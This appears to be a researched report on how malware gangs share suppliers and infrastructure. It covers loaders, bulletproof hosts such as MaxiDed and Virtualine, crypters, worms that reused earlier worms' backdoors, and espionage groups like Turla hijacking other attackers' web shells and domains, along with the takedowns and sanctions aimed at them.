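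*MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026) tried to map such relationships automatically, with mixed results. It compared 103,883 malware samples from 538 families, dating from 2010 to 2023. The software turned each sample's code, behavior and appearance in memory into a list of numbers, measured how far apart the lists were, and built a family tree from the distances. It linked SmokeLoader to Amadey, RedLine, Vidar, IcedID and the infostealer Raccoon. Published reports had already connected all five with SmokeLoader's deliveries, and the researchers think they resemble SmokeLoader because they use similar disguise methods and infrastructure.

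However, the tree also linked SmokeLoader to Gamaredon and ShadowPad, government hackers' tools with separate origins. It placed Gamaredon closer to SmokeLoader than four of SmokeLoader's five known payloads. The method also failed to group TrickBot with Conti, despite their well-documented connection, and instead linked both to Mirai, a botnet of devices such as home routers and cameras. Amalan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish delivery from shared code or accidental similarity. It can suggest pairs worth investigating, but the evidence that SmokeLoader delivered its known payloads comes from analysts who watched it happen.

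Analysts may see a downloader deliver different malware depending on the machine they run it on. For *Shedding Light on the Targeted Victim Profiles of Malicious Downloaders*, researchers ran downloaders 151,189 times over 12 months on virtual machines with different settings. Some downloaders delivered certain malware families more often to machines with a particular operating system, keyboard layout or browser profile.

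### What happens when police remove a loader

Takedowns give some idea of how much customers depend on one loader. Caballero and colleagues saw reason to target pay-per-install services because there seemed to be far fewer of them than malware families. But they also expected that criminals could easily set up new services, so they recommended finding and arresting the operators. For the same reason, a criminal who lost his botnet could rebuild it for a modest sum.

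*Marked for Disruption* tracked the effects of three police operations in late 2015. It used download records from 12 million computers, sampled one day a week for a year.

From October to December 2015, police redirected traffic meant for Dridex's servers, but the number of websites and servers delivering Dridex kept rising until the end of February 2016. The police may have blocked the servers that controlled Dridex and missed those that delivered it. Dorkbot's activity fell sharply after police seized some of its infrastructure in December 2015, but its activity had already been so erratic that the cause of the drop is uncertain.

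In November 2015, police raided and arrested the Moscow group behind Dyre, a banking trojan that relied on Upatre to reach victims. Upatre's activity dropped over the following weeks, which would make sense if Dyre had been its main source of income. But Upatre also delivered other malware families, and the researchers could not explain why arrests at Dyre would stop emails from spreading Upatre. In April 2016, Upatre switched from its earlier email services to a new set of Russian web addresses and a file-hosting site.

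The study followed the loaders and did not measure how quickly their customers moved elsewhere, but the QakBot takedown in August 2023 gives a rough idea. By September, email campaigns very similar to QakBot's were spreading another loader, DarkGate, and they soon added a third, Pikabot.

Operation Endgame made switching harder by attacking several loaders at once. In May 2024 police disrupted more than 100 servers used by SmokeLoader, IcedID, Pikabot, Bumblebee and others, and arrested four people. In April 2025 they pursued the customers of a pay-per-install service that ran on SmokeLoader, using a database seized from the service. Some of those customers had resold their purchases at a markup, much as LoaderAdv's affiliates seem to have done 15 years earlier.

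Police took down about 300 more servers in May 2025, and Bumblebee was again among the targets. Two months later, the OpManager intrusion began with Bumblebee. New versions of SmokeLoader also appeared in 2025, along with a new competitor, CastleLoader, which delivered RedLine and other programs. Customers needed someone to sell them infections, but they seldom had to rely on one seller for long.

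## Bulletproof hosting and crypters used by unrelated gangs

Malware gangs need servers for their malware to report to and ways to get their programs past antivirus software. Many gangs buy this help from outside suppliers, often the same ones. The operators of the infostealer StealC and the loader Matanbuchus paid Virtualine, a Russian-speaking hosting business, and so did five ransomware groups, including Qilin and DragonForce. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) attributes these names to TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The groups could all benefit from Virtualine without dealing with one another.

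### How a host survives complaints

Bulletproof hosts ignore complaints that would lead an ordinary hosting company to shut down a server, and some advertise this. Virtualine said on one crime forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026).

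Early bulletproof hosts, such as the Russian Business Network, ran their own networks with their own blocks of internet addresses. So much crime came from these addresses that defenders could recognize a whole block and refuse its traffic. The hosts also depended on larger networks to connect them to the internet. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) notes that they often switched from one of these networks to another, for example after a contract ended because of complaints.

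Later hosts rented servers from legitimate companies and resold them. Complaints went to the legitimate company, which might close one server while the reseller rented another elsewhere. Defenders could no longer block the company's whole address range without cutting off many innocent customers.

In March 2026 Virtualine advertised a plan for customers who had attracted an official police request. It would move the customer's server to an unaffiliated shell company and switch it back on. Some hosts also keep changing which rented machine relays the traffic for a customer's website, a service known as fast flux. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes one such service that spread its relays across 19 hosting companies.

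### What the MaxiDed records revealed

Outsiders can usually see only a bulletproof host's internet addresses. Researchers got a much better view of one host, MaxiDed, after Dutch and Thai police arrested two men and seized the company's servers in May 2018. The Dutch police team rebuilt MaxiDed's customer database, and *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyzes more than seven years of its orders, prices and payments. The records agreed with those from a police wiretap that had run for over two years.

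MaxiDed, which had no network of its own, ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants listed servers from legitimate hosting companies and stated what kinds of abuse each server allowed. MaxiDed found the customers, handled the payments and kept 20 percent. Customers didn't know the merchants existed. Some uses never appeared in the listings. When one of the researchers posed as a customer and asked for a server to control a botnet, the staff replied, "We don't mention what you want on the public list", and sent links to suitable servers.

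There were about 308,000 accounts, many of them apparently fake, but only 6,782 customers ever bought a server. Two-thirds of those customers bought at least one server that allowed abuse.

The prices were lower than most experts had assumed. The median price of a virtual server (a share of a physical machine) was $35 a month if abuse was allowed and $25 if it wasn't. For a whole machine, the medians were $146 and $95. Prices rose with the risk of complaints, and customers with riskier plans rented for shorter periods.

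| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Shut down early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% |
| Anonymous relays, private file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% |
| Gambling, link spam, illegal pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 20% |
| Scanning other people's networks | $164 | 46 days | 15% |
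| Sending traffic with a false source address | $174 | 31 days | 19% |

MaxiDed's customers paid in advance and got no refund if the legitimate host closed their server, so a short rental limited their losses. MaxiDed charged extra for help after a complaint, in one case a $300 "abuse fee". It sold cheap, replaceable servers more than protection. Even so, more than three-quarters of the servers in every category lasted until the end of the rental or longer. No single blocklist that the researchers checked had flagged more than 40 of the 906 internet addresses that customers used in 2017.

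The company took in $3.4 million over its lifetime. After paying the merchants and hosting companies, it had about $280,000 left, before wages and office costs. It lost money in 2017 and early 2018.

Noroozian and colleagues looked for weak points that police or companies could use against such a host:

- **Legitimate hosting companies.** MaxiDed's servers came from 394 of them. Fifteen supplied half of the servers that allowed abuse, but the merchants could have replaced them with others. Public registration records rarely showed that a reseller was involved, and none in the researchers' sample pointed to MaxiDed.
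- **Merchants.** Two of the 14 offered 89 percent of the servers that allowed abuse and made most of the sales. Arresting them would have hurt the business, but only someone with the internal records could tell how important they were.
- **Payments.** The payment company WebMoney handled most of the early revenue and could have cut MaxiDed off. By 2018 customers could also pay in bitcoin and several other cryptocurrencies.
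- **Costs.** Margins were so thin that a small rise in expenses might have made the business unsustainable.

The argument about costs is weaker than it looks, because MaxiDed's owners had another reason to keep it open. They also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service whose content included child sexual abuse material. It made about $4.4 million in profit. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed and left nearly $400,000 in bills unpaid. The owners might have accepted losses at MaxiDed to keep getting those servers.

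The remaining option was to seize the marketplace itself, which worked but is hard to repeat. The merchants could move their servers to another marketplace, and they still had plenty to sell because customers had bought only a fifth of the server packages that allowed abuse.

### When a shared crypter means cooperation

A crypter service sells the kind of repacking that pay-per-install customers often needed. It takes a customer's finished malware and returns a disguised copy, so the customer can concentrate on the malware itself.

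The TrickBot group had its own crypting team. In *ITG23 crypters highlight cooperation between cyber criminal groups*, IBM researchers Hammond, Villadsen and Mühr (2022) studied 13 crypters that they attributed to the group. They found these crypters on the group's own malware, including TrickBot and Conti, but also on Emotet, IcedID, QakBot and the ransomware MountLocker. They concluded that anyone whose malware carried one of the crypters probably belonged to the group or was its partner.

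The same pattern could arise if the group sold crypting to anyone who paid. The group's internal chats, leaked in February 2022, gave Hammond and colleagues better evidence than the files alone. A manager called Bentley ran the crypting team and regularly delivered disguised files to named associates. In December 2021 an associate called Tramp asked Bentley about crypting QakBot, and Bentley agreed to try. IBM first saw one of the crypters on QakBot in late February 2022. It then appeared on copies from both of QakBot's main distributors, which suggested an arrangement with QakBot's operators and not just with one distributor.

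The chats about Emotet are much stronger evidence of a partnership than a shared crypter is. In early 2021, months before Emotet returned, Bentley's team was preparing crypted files for someone called Veron, who seems to have been Emotet's contact with the group. In May the group's leader, Stern, asked Veron when they would start. Veron apologized for the delay and said part of the code needed rewriting for security. Veron also used the name Mors, and the IBM researchers note that Emotet had delivered copies of TrickBot tagged "mors".

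QakBot had also used CryptOne, a crypter that its makers offer as a service. If CryptOne appears on two malware families, the obvious explanation is that the operators of both bought it. But the difference between a commercial service and a group's own crypting team is not always clear. Bentley once mentioned a customer who took crypted files in batches of 30 to 100, so even the TrickBot group's team may have had some ordinary buyers.

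The TrickBot group broke into factions after Conti closed in May 2022. A year later, IBM's *Despite Conti shutdown, operators remain active and collaborative in new factions* reported that eight of the 13 crypters had disappeared. The other five, and two new ones, were being used on a wider range of malware, including the infostealers Vidar and LummaC2 and the ransomware families Royal and Black Basta. IBM took this as a sign that former colleagues were still cooperating. It had separately linked much of the new malware to attacks by those factions, which supports its view. But the leaked chats ended before the breakup, so they can't rule out that by 2023 the crypters' developers were selling to their old contacts one by one.

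Shared crypters can also make surveys of infected machines less accurate. Hammond and colleagues point out that antivirus software often misidentifies one malware family as another because both use the same crypter.

### How one customer's money helps the others

A host or crypter service has to run a website, take payments, answer messages and find new servers, and the cost of this work hardly depends on the number of customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs a host $20,000 a month. With 400 customers, each has to pay $50 on top of the cost of the server. A new gang that set up the same service just for itself would have to pay the full $20,000. If 300 customers left, the other 100 would have to pay $200 each, or the host would close.

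Customers therefore keep prices down for one another. At MaxiDed, a beginner could start with a $35 virtual server and stop after a month. Britain's National Crime Agency says in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* that such services "lower the barrier to entry for cybercriminals".

The customers who pay most may have nothing to do with malware. Of the 2026 payments to Virtualine that TRM Labs analyzed, nearly 44 percent came from a Russian drug marketplace, nearly 17 percent from a sextortion scheme, less than 5 percent from ransomware groups and 2 percent from other malware operators. If Virtualine's other income looked similar, drug sales contributed far more than ransomware to the income that kept its servers available to ransomware gangs.

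MaxiDed's finances suggest that this help matters more to a host than to its other customers. A host with thin margins needs every paying customer, but if it closes, its customers can probably rent from a competitor. One gang's rent therefore does little for any other particular gang. Gangs benefit more from there being enough criminal customers to support several competing hosts.

### Shared suppliers also create shared risks

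Customers of the same host can suffer for one another's crimes. The Virtualine case was about a customer whose website sold sexual images of children and adults. Virtualine kept hosting the site after warnings from police in three countries, and the court order that followed took away the web address that all Virtualine's customers used. Similarly, Russian police arrested two owners of Aeza Group, a host that also served infostealer and ransomware operators, for hosting a drug marketplace.

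Seizing a host's servers can expose customers who had avoided attention until then. MaxiDed's servers contained 66,886 orders and 26,562 support tickets, along with contact details and payment records. Paying in cryptocurrency doesn't remove this danger, because the public record of payments survives even if the host deletes its own files.

Crypters carry a similar risk. Once a security company can recognize a crypter, it has a way to find every malware family that uses it. IBM considered tracking the TrickBot group's crypters at least as important as tracking the malware inside them.

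### Sanctions and seizures in 2025 and 2026

Governments began to target the hosts themselves. On February 11, 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had supplied the LockBit ransomware group, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Users of at least four other ransomware families had also rented from it, according to Tech Monitor. Australia said Zservers had provided the infrastructure used to hold and release customer data stolen from the health insurer Medibank. Australia had never before imposed cyber sanctions on an organization, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

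The U.S. Department of the Treasury next sanctioned Aeza, a bulletproof hosting company based in St. Petersburg, on July 1. *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* lists among Aeza's customers the infostealers Meduza, Lumma and RedLine, the BianLian ransomware group and the drug marketplace BlackSprut. The sanctions froze any assets Aeza had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with it. Aeza kept operating through a new British company, Hypercore, which the United States and Britain sanctioned on November 19, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

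On the same day, those two countries and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host, and its director, Alexander Volosovik. Volosovik, known online as Yalishanda, had served LockBit, Evil Corp and Black Basta. The European Union followed with sanctions in July 2026. A day later, American prosecutors unsealed a 2024 indictment that charged him and two others over attacks in 21 states that caused losses of $62 million.

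Volosovik's fast-flux service was still serving thousands of websites in April 2026, five months after the first sanctions. It then went down for several days, and he disappeared from the forum where he advertised. A Russian court record shows that he was appealing against house arrest in a financial fraud case.

Before the shutdown, Intel 471 had been tracking 2,240 web domains belonging to Volosovik's customers. In June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those still used servers it had already linked to him. Someone else may have been running the service, or it may have continued unattended. The other 801 domains (36 percent) were inactive, but criminals often abandon domains, so some would have become inactive anyway. The figures measure the effect of his disappearance, not of the sanctions.

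Some customers moved their domains to other hosts, and 84 of them went to Cloudflare, a large legitimate company. A former reseller of Volosovik's service launched a replacement that charged $80 for one domain.

In May 2026, European police took down another supplier, First VPN Service, which hid its customers' locations. Two months later, the United States sanctioned the service, its administrator and the crypter seller Yegeniy Silayev, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026).

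On October 27 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it had seized Virtualine's main web address. TRM Labs cautioned that the seizure made the company harder to find but did not prove that its operators had stopped work or that customers had lost their servers. The department said in the same announcement that Virtualine was still hosting a website where its customer's clients uploaded and downloaded the illegal images.

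## Worms that entered through back doors left by others

A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can benefit from an earlier worm without any payment or contact, unlike gangs that pay the same supplier for a host or a crypter. Several worms of 2001 and 2004 got into computers through backdoors or programming mistakes left by earlier worms. These links are unusually clear because analysts could tell from the later worm's behavior which earlier worm it was scanning for.

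### Code Red II and Nimda

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Code Red II, which followed on August 4, used the same flaw but had unrelated code. It also left a copy of Windows' command program where outsiders could run it over the web. Russell, Maiffret and Permeh (2001), in *CodeRed II ARIS Incident Analysis*, warned that any attacker could use this backdoor, not just the worm's author.

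The worm existed only in memory. A day or two after infecting a server, it restarted the machine, which erased the worm but left the backdoor on the disk. Its author had also set it to stop spreading at the end of September. Microsoft's update closed the original hole but did not remove the backdoor.

An earlier worm, sadmind/IIS, had left the same kind of copy on some Microsoft servers. CERT/CC (2001), a security response center at Carnegie Mellon University, described in May how the worm broke into servers running Sun's Solaris and used them to attack Microsoft web servers and deface their pages. The leftover copy was probably an accident. In *Code Red II inspired by both Code Red and sadmind/IIS* (FitzGerald, 2001), a mailing-list exchange, Denis Normand suggested that Code Red II's author had noticed this side effect and adopted it on purpose. Nick FitzGerald, an antivirus consultant,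 replied that Code Red II didn't need the copy because it also opened a much larger backdoor.

Nimda appeared on September 18, 2001, and searched for the back doors that both earlier worms had left. It chose internet addresses at random, favoring those close to the infected machine's own, and tested the web servers it found. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) lists 16 requests that Nimda made to a server. Four tried Code Red II's back door, and the other 12 tried a separate flaw in Microsoft's software. Nimda also spread through email, shared network folders and web pages on infected servers. CERT/CC did not suggest that Nimda's author had written either of the earlier worms.

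The backdoors gave Nimda extra victims only where it had no other way in. The sadmind/IIS worm had entered Microsoft servers through the same flaw that Nimda tried, so its backdoors mattered mainly on servers whose owners had since fixed that flaw. Code Red II had used a different flaw, so its backdoors could let Nimda into a server that was safe from Nimda's own attack.

Nobody seems to have counted how many servers Nimda entered through back doors left by other worms. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) counts the machines that attacked the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory with Code Red, Code Red II and Nimda. It reports 125,000 with Code Red II and 63,000 with Nimda, though the Nimda figure may be too low because it covers only attacks over the web. About 20,000 machines had two of the three worms, and 1,000 had all three.

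At most a third of the Nimda machines had also attacked the laboratory with Code Red II. The share that Nimda entered through the backdoor could be higher, because many servers with Code Red II may never have attacked this laboratory. But neglected servers could also have caught both worms independently, so Nimda's requests for the backdoor are much better evidence that it used the backdoor than the overlap is.

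### Deadhat, Doomjuice and the backdoor left by Mydoom

Mydoom began spreading by email in late January 2004. On each infected machine, it opened a backdoor that let anyone run a program there by sending it in the right format. Network Computing reported that the security company Symantec saw a lot of scanning for this backdoor within days.

Deadhat, also called Vesser, appeared on February 7. It scanned internet addresses for the backdoors of the first two versions of Mydoom, and removed Mydoom from the machines it entered, according to the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure. Deadhat could also spread without Mydoom, by putting copies of itself in the shared folder of the file-sharing program SoulSeek under names that might tempt people to download them. Unlike Mydoom's backdoor, Deadhat's update channel accepted files only from someone with a cryptographic key.

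F-Secure found Doomjuice two days later. This worm could spread only through Mydoom's backdoor, which it looked for by trying random addresses. It used its victims' machines to flood Microsoft's website with requests, and it saved Mydoom's source code on their hard drives.

Several researchers concluded from the source code that Mydoom's author had also written Doomjuice. Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure called the code proof in the Chicago Tribune's *'Mydoom' Creators Start Up 'Doomjuice'* (2004). His blog post *More information on Doomjuice* (Mikko, 2004) suggests that Mydoom's authors spread the code to protect themselves. The police were looking for them, and having the code would be the best evidence against them unless tens of thousands of other people had it too. *MyDoom author may be covering tracks* (Lemos, 2004) reported that Microsoft and SCO, a software company that Mydoom had attacked,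 were each offering a $250,000 reward.

Mydoom's author plausibly wrote Doomjuice too, but he could have given the code to someone else. If he wrote both, he was using his own backdoor and no second group gained anything, whereas a stranger's use of it would have been uncoordinated reuse. F-Secure and Lemos mention no similar suspicion about Deadhat.

Other people were very likely using the backdoor as well. One member of a security mailing list collected about 27 files in 12 hours, eight of them distinct, and asked how many programs were exploiting Mydoom. FitzGerald (2004), in *DoomJuice.A, Mydoom.A source code*, replied that he had seen copies of Mydoom's second version, two new downloaders and a small program that might have been meant to shut Mydoom down. A single author would have had no obvious reason to send all of these.

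Estimates of how many computers Doomjuice infected vary widely. Hypponen said at least 30,000, while Kaspersky's *Author of Mydoom produces a new worm threatening Microsoft* (2004) gives more than 100,000. On another mailing list, a member noted that antivirus companies were rating the new worm as uncommon. Evron replied in *Outbreak warning* (2004) that a worm spreading this way "can't become huge for obvious reasons", though he added that companies were using confusing names for the new worms. Tens of thousands is probably the safest estimate. There is no comparable figure for Deadhat.

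### Dabber and the mistake in Sasser's code

Sasser, which began spreading on May 1, 2004, left an opening by accident. Each infected machine ran a file server that passed the worm on to new victims, and the server's code contained a security flaw. A researcher known as mandragore wrote a program that exploited it, and by May 13 someone had used that program to build a new worm, Dabber.

The Dabber worm scanned the internet for the Sasser worm's file server and could infect only machines running it. Dabber then shut Sasser down and opened its own backdoor, according to IT World Canada's *New worm targets Sasser code flaw*. LURHQ, the security company that discovered Dabber, told The Register (2004) that it had seen worms use other worms' backdoors but had never seen one spread through a vulnerability in another worm.

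There was little reason to suspect Sasser's author of writing Dabber. The code for exploiting the flaw was public, so Dabber's author needed no inside knowledge, and German police had already arrested a suspect in the Sasser case.

Dabber seems to have stayed small, although no reliable total exists. Joe Stewart of LURHQ said in InformationWeek's *New Worm Targets Sasser-Infected Systems* that his company was seeing "one or two scans an hour". The Register suggested that the worm's complicated way of spreading might be holding it back. Kletnieks (2004), in *Worm of the worm?*, was struck that it could spread at all. He compared it to a human virus that could pass only between people with contagious measles. Such a virus would not normally get far, but Dabber spread because so many machines had Sasser.

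### DoublePulsar and WannaCry

In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, broke into Windows machines through a flaw in the way they share files. Another, DoublePulsar, was a backdoor that attackers could install once they were in. Many people used the leaked tools to break into machines and install the backdoor, according to the security company Rapid7 (2019). Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw on March 14, but many machines still didn't have it when the ransomware worm WannaCry struck on May 12.

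WannaCry checked whether a machine already had the DoublePulsar back door and, if so, used it to install the ransomware. If not, it first broke in with EternalBlue and installed DoublePulsar itself. Cisco Talos, a security research group, described EternalBlue as the means of initial entry. Panda Security (2017) reported soon after the outbreak that WannaCry had used EternalBlue on every infected computer the company knew about. The worm infected about 200,000 machines in 150 countries, according to Cybereason.

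WannaCry installed the DoublePulsar backdoor itself, so an investigator who found the backdoor on a victim's machine would need a record from before the attack to show that someone else had put it there earlier.

The earlier copies of DoublePulsar probably gave WannaCry few extra victims. Attackers typically installed them through the same flaws that WannaCry exploited, so WannaCry could have got in anyway unless the owner had since fixed those flaws. The copies may still have saved it some time. Malwarebytes' *The worm that spreads WanaCrypt0r* describes the worm trying its attack several times and checking for DoublePulsar after each attempt. But WannaCry was fast even without them. The researcher msuiche reports in *WannaCry the largest ransom ware infection in history* that it infected a decoy machine in France within three minutes of the machine being connected to the internet.

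### Gaining from a worm and depending on it

Earlier infections helped Nimda and WannaCry spread, but neither worm needed them. Doomjuice and Dabber could spread only to machines that other malware had already infected. Deadhat spread mainly through Mydoom's backdoor, but also through file sharing.

A simple model that Staniford and colleagues fitted to Code Red helps show what this difference means in practice:

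da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, and t is time in hours. K is the number of machines that one infected machine can take over per hour at the start, when almost all targets are not yet infected. A worm that tries random addresses finds targets less often when there are fewer of them, so K falls as owners fix their machines. For Code Red, K was about 1.8 on July 19, 2001, and about 0.7 when the worm became active again on August 1. The researchers inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in between.

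Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worm can reach 80,000 servers by itself and another 10,000 only through an older worm's backdoor. If K, the number of servers each infected server compromises per hour at the start, is 1.6 without the backdoors, it is 1.8 with them. Starting from one machine, the worm will have infected about 7,400 servers after five hours, compared with 2,900 without the backdoors. Its proportional lead then shrinks, because it ends up with 90,000 servers instead of 80,000. If owners remove every backdoor before the outbreak, the worm spreads more slowly but still infects 80,000 servers.

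A worm that can get in only through the backdoors can infect at most 10,000 machines. If it scans at the same speed as the other worm, its K is 0.2, and its numbers double every three and a half hours at first, compared with every 23 minutes for the other worm. Once owners have removed half the backdoors, doubling takes about seven hours, and once they have removed them all, the worm can't infect any new machines.

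Doomjuice faced this problem from the start. Experts quoted in eWeek's *MyDoom.C Slams Into Microsoft.com* (MyDoom.C is another name for Doomjuice) expected it to have trouble spreading widely inside companies, because most had probably already removed Mydoom from their computers. But removing Mydoom would not remove Doomjuice from machines it had already infected, because Doomjuice started whenever Windows did and had no end date.

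A backdoor can also outlast the worm that made it. Code Red II stopped spreading on October 1, 2001, as its author had planned, but that did not remove its backdoors from the servers' disks. Mydoom also stopped on schedule, and InternetNews' *MyDoom Ends but Open Ports Attracting Mutants* reported that analysts expected more programs to arrive through the openings it had left. Dabber, however, entered through a flaw in Sasser's own file server, so it had no way in once an owner removed Sasser.

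*A Snapshot of Global Internet Worm Activity* (Song, 2001) reported that Nimda was still making about 5 billion infection attempts a day in November 2001, after Code Red II had died out. Nimda's ability to spread by email and other routes suggests that it didn't need the backdoors Code Red II had left. The continued infection attempts are weaker evidence, because many of those backdoors were probably still there.

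Nimda was still circulating more than two years later, according to slides from ICIR (2005), Paxson's research center. By then someone had released Code Red II again, with a new stop date in October 2003. According to the slides, 80 percent of those infections were cleaned up because another worm, Blaster, arrived that August, which presumably got owners to check and repair their machines.

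## Web shells, leaked credentials and control servers reused by other attackers

Intruders seldom clean up after themselves. They may leave a hidden script on a web server, malware that keeps checking for commands, or a published list of stolen passwords. The victim often doesn't know about these, and fixing the original flaw doesn't remove them, just as it didn't remove the backdoors that Nimda searched for.

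An attacker can use what another attacker left behind if he can find it, can get any password or key it needs, and reaches it while it still works. A script with an unpredictable file name is hard to find. A backdoor that accepts only encrypted commands is useless without the key, and a stolen password stops working once its owner changes it.

### Many groups on the same Exchange servers

A web shell is a small script, planted on a web server, that runs commands for anyone who can reach it. In early 2021 attackers planted thousands of them through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which many organizations use to run their own email. The flaws let attackers take over any vulnerable server they could reach, without needing a password.

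Several espionage groups knew of the Exchange flaws before Microsoft released a fix on March 2. ESET (2021), a security company, saw the group Tick use them on February 28, and three more groups soon followed. From March 3, many others attacked Exchange servers in bulk. ESET identified more than ten groups and found web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries. The real number of servers was higher, because ESET could count only those that ran its products.

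In some cases several groups attacked the same organization. ESET said it could not rule out that some groups had taken over other groups' web shells instead of exploiting the flaws themselves. But each group could also have broken in separately, since an unpatched server was open to all of them.

ESET's best candidate for a group that took over other attackers' web shells was DLTMiner, a campaign that used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency. From March 5, DLTMiner's downloaders appeared on several servers that other attackers had already targeted. ESET found no pattern in the shells there, whereas another attacker, who targeted about 650 servers, always used the same shell name and folder. The lack of a pattern would be consistent with DLTMiner's operators using whatever shells they found, but they could also have exploited the flaws directly, and ESET called the takeover only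 a possibility.

The names of the shells are another weak clue. An unidentified intruder installed a backdoor called ShadowPad at two companies, one in East Asia and one in the Middle East. The shells there had the same names and locations as shells from two other sets of attacks. The intruder might have taken over shells that those attackers had planted, but might also have used the same attack program as they did, or been one of them. Better evidence would be a server log in which one group creates a shell and another later sends commands through it.

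### How Turla used Iranian web shells

The evidence of reuse is much stronger for Turla, an espionage group that the United States attributes to the FSB, Russia's security service. A joint advisory from the American signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2019), and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described backdoors that computers linked to Iranian hackers had apparently installed and that Turla's computers later accessed.

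Turla also searched internet addresses in at least 35 countries for one Iranian web shell. Investigators recovered a log of the search from one of Turla's victims. It covered more than 3,500 addresses and marked promising ones with "!!!MAY BE SHELL!!!". When Turla found a shell, it appeared to use it to get in and then install its own tools.

Turla needed encryption keys to use the shells it found, because they accepted only encrypted commands. It had broken into computers that the Iranians used for their operations and stolen files and records of their typing, which may be how it got the keys. The stolen material included lists of active victims, but Turla's scanning suggests that it still didn't know where all the shells were. The two agencies concluded that the people behind the Iranian tools almost certainly didn't know what Turla was doing.

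Few attackers could do all this. Most would have to rely on shells that need no key, or on shells whose key is public.

### The FBI removes shells through the shells themselves

Exchange server owners removed thousands of web shells in March 2021, but hundreds remained in the United States at the end of the month. Microsoft and others had released tools for finding them. The Justice Department suggested that owners may have had trouble with the remaining shells because each had its own file name and location.

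On April 13, with a court's permission, the FBI removed hundreds of the web shells by sending a command through each one that made the server delete it. This showed that someone other than the group that planted a shell could use it to control the server, at least if they knew where the shell was.

The FBI removed only one early group's web shells. It did not install Microsoft's fix or look for other malware that attackers had added through the shells. Attackers could therefore still have access to a server after the FBI removed its shell, or use the same flaw to install a new one.

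### What $20 domain names revealed

Malware often finds its control server through a domain name. If the operators stop renewing the name, anyone can buy it. Infected machines will continue to contact it, and the new owner can give them orders unless the malware checks that orders come from the original operators.

The security company watchTowr tried this with web shells. *Backdooring Your Backdoors*, which it published in January 2025, explains that people who wrote free web shells often hid a callback in the code to learn where other criminals had installed them. The company collected old shells, extracted the domain names and bought more than 40 that nobody owned anymore, for about $20 each. More than 4,000 working backdoors then contacted those domains. Some were on government systems in Bangladesh, China and Nigeria, including the website of Nigeria's Federal High Court, and others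 were at universities in Thailand, China and South Korea.

Many of the shells loaded an invisible image from the author's domain. A browser's request for an image usually includes the address of the page or site it came from, so the domain's owner learns where the shell is. One shell also sent its password. Another well-known shell, c99shell, had a flaw that let outsiders bypass any password the attacker had set. Whoever owned an old domain could therefore sometimes find a shell and get into it.

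The total of 4,000 is weak evidence about web shells in general, because a single type accounted for more than 3,900 compromised web domains. That type's image loaded only when someone opened the page in a browser, so people were still visiting these sites, perhaps including the original attackers. Newer browsers tend to report only the site's name, and the domain's owner would then have to search the site for the shell.

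watchTowr recorded the requests and sent no commands, so it did not test how many machines it could have controlled. It later handed the domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, a security organization, so that they would not expire again and fall to a criminal.

### Turla buys Andromeda's old domains

Someone had already used expired domains for spying. Andromeda was a common criminal malware family in the early 2010s, and one version from 2013 or earlier spread on USB drives. In December 2021, someone at a Ukrainian organization plugged in an infected drive and opened what looked like a folder. Andromeda installed itself and began trying to contact its control servers, although several of their domain names had expired or were controlled by researchers.

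In January 2022 a new owner registered one of the expired domain names. Mandiant, a security company, attributes the registration to a group it suspects is Turla and says the group registered at least three such domains. *C0026* (2023), an entry in the public attack catalog MITRE ATT&CK, also makes only a tentative attribution, saying that several of the tools and tactics fit Turla's past behavior.

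For months the new owners did little beyond collecting information about the infected machines. On September 6, 2022, they sent the Ukrainian organization's machine a tool for exploring it and its network. Two days later they installed a backdoor and began copying documents, mostly recent ones. Mandiant saw several infected machines contact the domains but saw only one receive the group's own tools. The control servers were online for only a few days at a time, with gaps of several weeks.

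The group did not need to choose its victims in advance. Andromeda was still infecting machines in many industries years after its heyday, so the group could wait to see which ones contacted it. Mandiant also warned that defenders with many alerts may overlook such old malware.

This is a clear case of uncoordinated reuse, in which Andromeda went on finding new victims for whoever bought its old domains.

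### Taking over servers still in use

Turla has also used servers that other groups were still running. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) estimates that Turla used the tools or infrastructure of at least six other groups in seven years. One was a group linked to Kazakhstan, whose backdoor Turla tried to use in 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage*. Turla reached targets in Ukraine through machines infected with the loader Amadey.

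Starting in November 2022, Turla broke into the control servers of a Pakistan-based espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0156. How Turla got in is unknown. It then used the group's backdoors to install its own on Afghan government computers, including at the foreign ministry and the intelligence agency. In August 2024, for example, it used an infection that Storm-0156 had established five months earlier.

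In India, Turla mostly stayed on Storm-0156's own servers. Some of these held files stolen from military and defense organizations, which Turla could read without accessing the victims' computers. Microsoft saw Turla use a Storm-0156 backdoor to reach an Indian victim's computer only once. Microsoft suggests that Russian politics or the division of work within the FSB may explain the difference from Afghanistan, or that it missed some of Turla's activity in India.

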